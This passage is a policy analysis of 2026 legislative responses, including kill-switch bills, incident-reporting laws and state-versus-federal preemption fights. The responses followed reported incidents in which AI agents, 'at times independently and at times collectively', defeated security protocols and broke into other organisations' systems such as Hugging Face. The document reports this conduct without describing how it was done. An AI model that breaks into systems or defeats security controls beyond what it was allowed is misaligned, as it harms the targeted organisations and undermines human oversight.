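### What the incidents caused

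The clearest response is Governor Newsom's order of 18 September. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions AI agents that worked, "at times independently and at times collectively", to defeat companies' security protocols. It gives a group of experts two months to recommend changes to state law, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). They are to consider the new definition of "critical safety incident" and a "kill switch" for frontier models, similar to the shutdown duty in SB 1047. Newsom had vetoed tougher rules two years earlier, according to Kuang's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

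The order also speeds up SB 813 and AB 1405, two laws on independent verifiers and AI auditors that Newsom had signed earlier in September. Legislators had introduced both in early 2025, so the incidents can explain why the order speeds them up, but not why they were introduced. Newsom wrote only that his recent actions had occurred "against the backdrop" of the agents' behaviour and of apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI.

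Other measures were under way before the breach, so it did not prompt them. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois' law five days before the agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems, and in 2024 the EU set the date its enforcement powers would take effect. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the congressional draft behind the FRONTIER Act on 4 June. Ten days later, Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that state lawmakers were returning with narrower bills after governors had vetoed or derailed the broader ones.

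The AI Kill Switch Act is harder to classify. It would require the largest developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so, and make them report certain incidents and preserve the evidence. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the posted draft is dated 13 July. Even OpenAI didn't know then that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, announced the bill ten days later, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, names the breach as one of two problems the bill addresses. In August Lieu said the continuing hacks made the bill more urgent, according to his office. So the breach didn't inspire the draft, but it may have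 brought the announcement forward or won the bill some supporters.

| Measure | State of play before the breach became public | Role of the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Newsom's order to redefine critical safety incidents | Nothing under way | Caused it |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Signed on 6 July | None |
| EU powers over model providers | Start date fixed in 2024 | None on the date, though they gave the AI Office something to ask about |
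| AI Incident Reporting Act | Text dated 23 June | None on the text |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft released in June | May have influenced its final wording |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Draft dated 13 July | Cannot be separated |
| White House Accord | No accord announced | Cannot be separated from the alarm over Mythos and the industry's own calls to slow down |

The alarm over Mythos shows that a warning can prompt a government to act before anything goes wrong. Anthropic restricted the model's release in April because it could find thousands of software vulnerabilities. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the White House, which had opposed AI regulation until then, briefly considered reviewing such models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary. On 12 June, a month before the Hugging Face breach, the government also used export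 controls to block non-US citizens' access to Mythos and its sister model Fable.

### How accidents turn into laws

Political scientists have long studied why some accidents lead to laws. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon argued that a law becomes likely when three things coincide: people recognise a problem, somebody has a worked-out solution, and the politics are favourable. He called this a policy window. It may close within months, so advocates usually need a bill ready beforehand.

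In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, which can open a policy window. He defined a focusing event as one that is sudden and fairly rare, does harm or suggests that greater harm is possible, affects a particular place or group, and becomes known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Such an event draws attention to a problem, but organised groups still have to turn that attention into law.

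US drug law is an example of a quick response. In autumn 1937, Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that a Tennessee company had made with a poisonous solvent, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. No law required the company to test it for safety. The FDA could seize the bottles only because "elixir" implied that the medicine contained alcohol, and it contained none. Congress had been arguing over a new drug law since 1933. President Roosevelt signed one in June 1938, about eight months after the deaths became known. Its requirement that companies show new drugs to be safe took effect at once.

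The Equifax breach of 2017, by contrast, didn't lead to a national law on reporting data breaches, although members of Congress had been proposing one for years. Thieves took the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit reporting company, which waited almost six weeks after discovering the theft to announce it. Congress held hearings, and the following year it made credit freezes free. One major obstacle to a national reporting law was a dispute about whether it should override stronger state laws, which is also the main dispute over the FRONTIER Act.

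Both events were sudden and well publicised, and Congress had bills available each time. The outcomes probably differed because the medicine had killed children, which overcame the remaining objections to the drug bill, whereas most victims of the Equifax theft never knew whether it had cost them anything.

The Hugging Face breach looks more like Equifax. It was sudden and alarming, but it harmed one company, which recovered, and it left no group of victims to lobby for a law. The spring's break-ins couldn't be focusing events while nobody knew about them. Birkland's account would therefore predict plenty of attention but few new laws, which fits the record up to 4 December. However, even Roosevelt's drug law took eight months, so it is too early to conclude that Congress won't respond with a law.

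### What each explanation predicts

People give at least five reasons why binding rules lagged behind the warnings. All five can be partly true, but each predicts something that the others don't.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|
| Regulators were not told | Officials act soon after they learn of an incident |
| Laws waited for harm | Problems with identifiable victims get laws first |
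| Lawmaking and start dates are slow | The rules work once they are in force |
| Politicians and companies opposed the rules | Similar bills pass or fail according to who opposes them |
| Lawmakers were deliberately cautious | Those who wait gather evidence and change course when it arrives |

### Regulators were not told

A legislature can't respond to an event nobody has noticed, and developers missed most of their own agents' break-ins in the first half of 2026. Officials moved fairly quickly once the Hugging Face breach was public. Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI within two weeks of its announcement, and Newsom's order came 59 days after the announcement.

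The most interesting evidence for this explanation comes from New York, where amendments to the RAISE Act, signed by Governor Hochul on 27 March, removed autonomous behaviour from the events that developers must report. If Anthropic had found Claude's January break-in by February instead of August, the state's legislators would have had an example of what they were about to remove. They might have removed it anyway, since they also wanted to match California's text.

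But officials' ignorance of incidents doesn't explain why so few governments had rules in the first place. In 2024, California's legislators voted to make autonomous behaviour reportable when they had only laboratory tests and predictions as evidence, and other lawmakers could read the same tests. The explanation is also partly circular, because one reason officials weren't told about incidents is that no law clearly required it.

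### Laws waited for harm

Legislators pass laws much more easily in response to an identifiable victim than to a risk. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, prompted the sponsor of HB 286, Utah's 2026 frontier AI bill, to write it. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Axios reports that when legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee cut back their frontier AI bills in spring 2026, they kept the parts on chatbots.

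Some lawyers expect the pattern to continue. After the November elections, National Law Review predicted that comprehensive federal legislation might stay out of reach "absent a major AI incident". The publication evidently doesn't count the Hugging Face breach as a major incident.

The habit of waiting for harm explains the content of the state laws better than their timing. California, New York and Illinois all passed frontier AI laws before any catastrophe of the kind those laws describe, while Utah's bill failed even though there had already been a victim. But most of the reporting clauses in the state laws apply only after somebody has died or been injured, so a state can pass such a law years in advance and still hear about a dangerous agent too late.

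### Lawmaking and start dates are slow

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the EU's institutions signed it in June 2024. Laws usually take effect some time after they are signed, so that companies can prepare and authorities can hire staff. The table shows the number of days from signature to the date when each duty or power began, or is due to begin.

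| Law | Signed | Starts | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 | 94 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 179 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 27 March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 280 |
| AI Act: reporting duty for models | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2025 | 415 |
| AI Act: power to enforce that duty | 13 June 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 780 |
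| AI Act: reporting duty for high-risk systems, in practice | 13 June 2024 | 2 December 2027 | 1,267 |
| CIRCIA (US cyberattack reporting) | 15 March 2022 | Not in force by 4 December 2026 | 1,725 so far |

New York's wait, counted from Hochul's first signature in December 2025, is more than a year. The whole known series of break-ins, which began in January 2026, took place in that time. Doug Fiefia, the Republican sponsor of Utah's bill, told a conference in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. He was objecting to a proposed three-year freeze on state laws, but by that standard the AI Act's 780 days are also a long time.

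Slowness doesn't seem to have been the main problem, because SB 53 was in force throughout 2026 and Cal OES still concluded that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face breach. Earlier start dates for the New York and Illinois laws would have changed nothing, because their reporting triggers are the same as California's. Timing clearly mattered only in the EU, where OpenAI admitted its part in the breach 12 days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, which may protect the company from a fine.

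Slow lawmaking did more damage by letting the content of laws go out of date than by delaying when they took effect. Starting the AI Act earlier, for example, would only have brought its outdated definition of a serious incident into force sooner.

### Politicians and companies opposed the rules

Utah's HB 286 is the best-documented case of political opposition in 2026. It closely resembled SB 53, with the same thresholds for computing power and revenue. According to Better Utah Institute, a progressive advocacy group, the bill would have required large developers to publish plans for safety and child protection, and to report safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if there was imminent danger. Penalties would have gone up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

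A committee of the Utah House of Representatives voted eight to none on 27 January to recommend the bill. On 5 February the full House "circled" it, setting it aside without a vote, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). A week later, the White House's one-sentence memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) called the bill "unfixable" and contrary to the administration's AI agenda. The bill went back to the rules committee on 3 March, and BillTrack50 (2026) lists it among the bills not passed on 6 March.

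Two press accounts misreport how the Utah bill failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says the bill died in the Senate, which it never reached. UPR's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says the memo came days before the House set the bill aside. The House had actually done so a week before the memo, so the memo can't have caused that decision. But Axios reported on 15 February that White House officials had spent the previous two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill, so some of those conversations may have come before the House acted.

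The memo probably stopped the bill from coming back. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah advocacy group, told Axios that the memo had created enough confusion "to doom" the bill (*White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny*, 2026). McKay supported the bill, so she had a reason to blame the White House. Still, no other well-known obstacle had appeared since the committee's unanimous vote, and Fiefia later withdrew the bill.

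The Nebraska and Tennessee bills had also resembled California's and New York's laws before the White House contacted legislators. Tennessee's sponsor, Ken Yager, told a committee that his bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House". Florida's House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill that the state Senate had passed, and said he shared the administration's view of state AI laws. Fifty Republican state lawmakers wrote to President Trump to object to the pressure.

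These cases are the strongest evidence for any of the five explanations. Legislators in all these states knew about the same laboratory tests, and none knew about the January break-in. Similar proposals became law in three states with Democratic governors but failed or were scaled back in Republican states whose lawmakers the White House had contacted.

Attempts to override state laws directly have been less successful. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Republicans in Congress tried again that November (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for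 a "minimally burdensome national standard", and in July the FTC sought comments on a statement that federal rules can override conflicting state AI laws.

Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of these steps is a federal statute. The three state laws on frontier developers therefore stand. Colorado, however, replaced its 2024 law on AI discrimination with a weaker one in May 2026, after xAI and the Justice Department had sued over the original. But the governor had signed the original with reservations, and the state had already postponed it once, so the lawsuits may only have sped up a retreat.

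Corporate lobbying is also well documented, but there is less evidence of its effect on reporting rules. According to CSIS, a requirement for outside evaluations faced "fierce opposition" in New York, and legislators removed it. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI bill in May 2026, but he signed it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). No source shows a company asking New York to drop autonomous behaviour from its list of reportable incidents.

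AI companies and investors are also on both sides of the debate over regulation. In the midterm elections, a network called Leading the Future spent at least $54 million in favour of light federal regulation, and its rival Public First spent more than $63 million in favour of stricter rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future's donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic provided half of the $80 million that Public First had raised when Scripps News published *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

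Leading the Future spent about $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, in a congressional primary. Public First spent $15 million supporting him. This spending can't explain why rules were late, because Bores lost in June 2026, after New York had passed and amended his law. It could make other legislators more hesitant to regulate AI, although California's Scott Wiener won his seat with Public First's help.

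Opponents can stop a federal bill at any one of several points, because it has to pass both chambers, attract 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a veto. This explains the lack of a federal law fairly well. It explains much less about Europe, where the rules passed and the difficulty was in their wording.

### Lawmakers were deliberately cautious

Some people think it was right to wait. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia's business school, argues that frontier AI is changing too fast for familiar oversight, and that policy should above all encourage companies to disclose problems quickly. "The worst scenario", he told Buie-Moltz in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, would be one in which companies hide weaknesses because they fear a report will automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

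According to Keith, CCIA head Matt Schruers told the December conference that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. Otherwise, a company could pay for an audit every year without anyone learning whether its models are safe.

Good evidence supports this view. The laboratory tests of 2023 to 2025 often used contrived situations. The EU and Colorado both legislated early, but the EU ended up with a definition that fits agents badly, and Colorado replaced its law before any court had ruled on the suits against it. A legislator who looked only at those two laws could reasonably decide to wait a year.

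Newsom came closest to doing what the cautious recommend, which is to change course when evidence arrives. He vetoed SB 1047, asked experts for advice, signed a narrower law exactly a year later, and ordered a review of its definition when the incidents of 2026 showed what it missed. But the narrower law also delayed the evidence, because it didn't require developers to report the events that would have exposed its gaps. California learned about those events from company announcements and outside researchers.

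In Utah, the White House did not act as if it were waiting for better evidence. In its memo, it neither argued that the evidence was weak nor proposed anything narrower. Someone waiting for better evidence would have had good reason to keep the bill's incident reports, which impose little burden, and drop the rest. A source told Axios that an official said there was nothing Fiefia could do to satisfy him. A Utah senator said the administration had raised national security concerns but did not explain them.

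The timing of disclosures is rough evidence against the claim that enforcement discourages companies from reporting incidents. Few rules clearly required companies to report the spring's break-ins, so they had little reason to fear punishment for a late report. Google nevertheless kept quiet about Gemini's break-ins for about seven weeks after it learned of them, and OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. After state attorneys general began sending demands and subpoenas in August, OpenAI and Anthropic published more incidents in September and October than they had in the spring.

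This isn't a clean test, because outside researchers were finding incidents by then, so the companies may have wanted to publish first, and nobody can count the incidents they didn't disclose. Laseter could also reply that subpoenas after a scandal are different from a standing rule that punishes every report. That is a fair reason to protect companies that report promptly, as aviation does, but it doesn't justify having no duty to report. His colleague Chris Parker, who compares the problem to product recalls, recommends both incentives to disclose and "credible consequences" for companies that fail to act.

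Caution therefore explains Newsom's veto and perhaps the modest scope of SB 53. But it proved a weak argument for having no reporting rules in 2026, because the voluntary system it relied on was slow and outsiders supplied much of what that system revealed.

### What could change in 2027

Some of the obstacles will soon weaken. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, so start dates will no longer be an excuse in either state. Two days later Democrats take over Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they will have 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. If every Democrat voted together, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto.

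The parties' positions have shifted since the summer. In February Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, a Republican, said AI regulation should be left to the states. By September he was urging Congress to create a national framework with mandatory safety reports (Gehrke, 2026, *As Trump bashes AI guardrails, Utah governor calls for whistleblower protection*). President Trump, meanwhile, called concerns about AI a "HOAX". Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, hasn't yet agreed to the changes.

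On 4 December, Congress had no consensus on which proposals to adopt or whether to override state laws, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). At the conference that week, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center expected a comprehensive federal law within a year.

Utah may provide a more useful test. Fiefia won a seat in the state Senate in November and plans to bring back his bill, which failed despite a committee's unanimous vote, in the coming session. If it passes while the White House still objects, the incidents of 2026 will be much of the reason, though Fiefia's election victory and the change in Cox's position will also have helped. If it fails again, after a year in which agents from several developers broke into other people's computers, it will be hard to attribute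 the failure to a lack of evidence.
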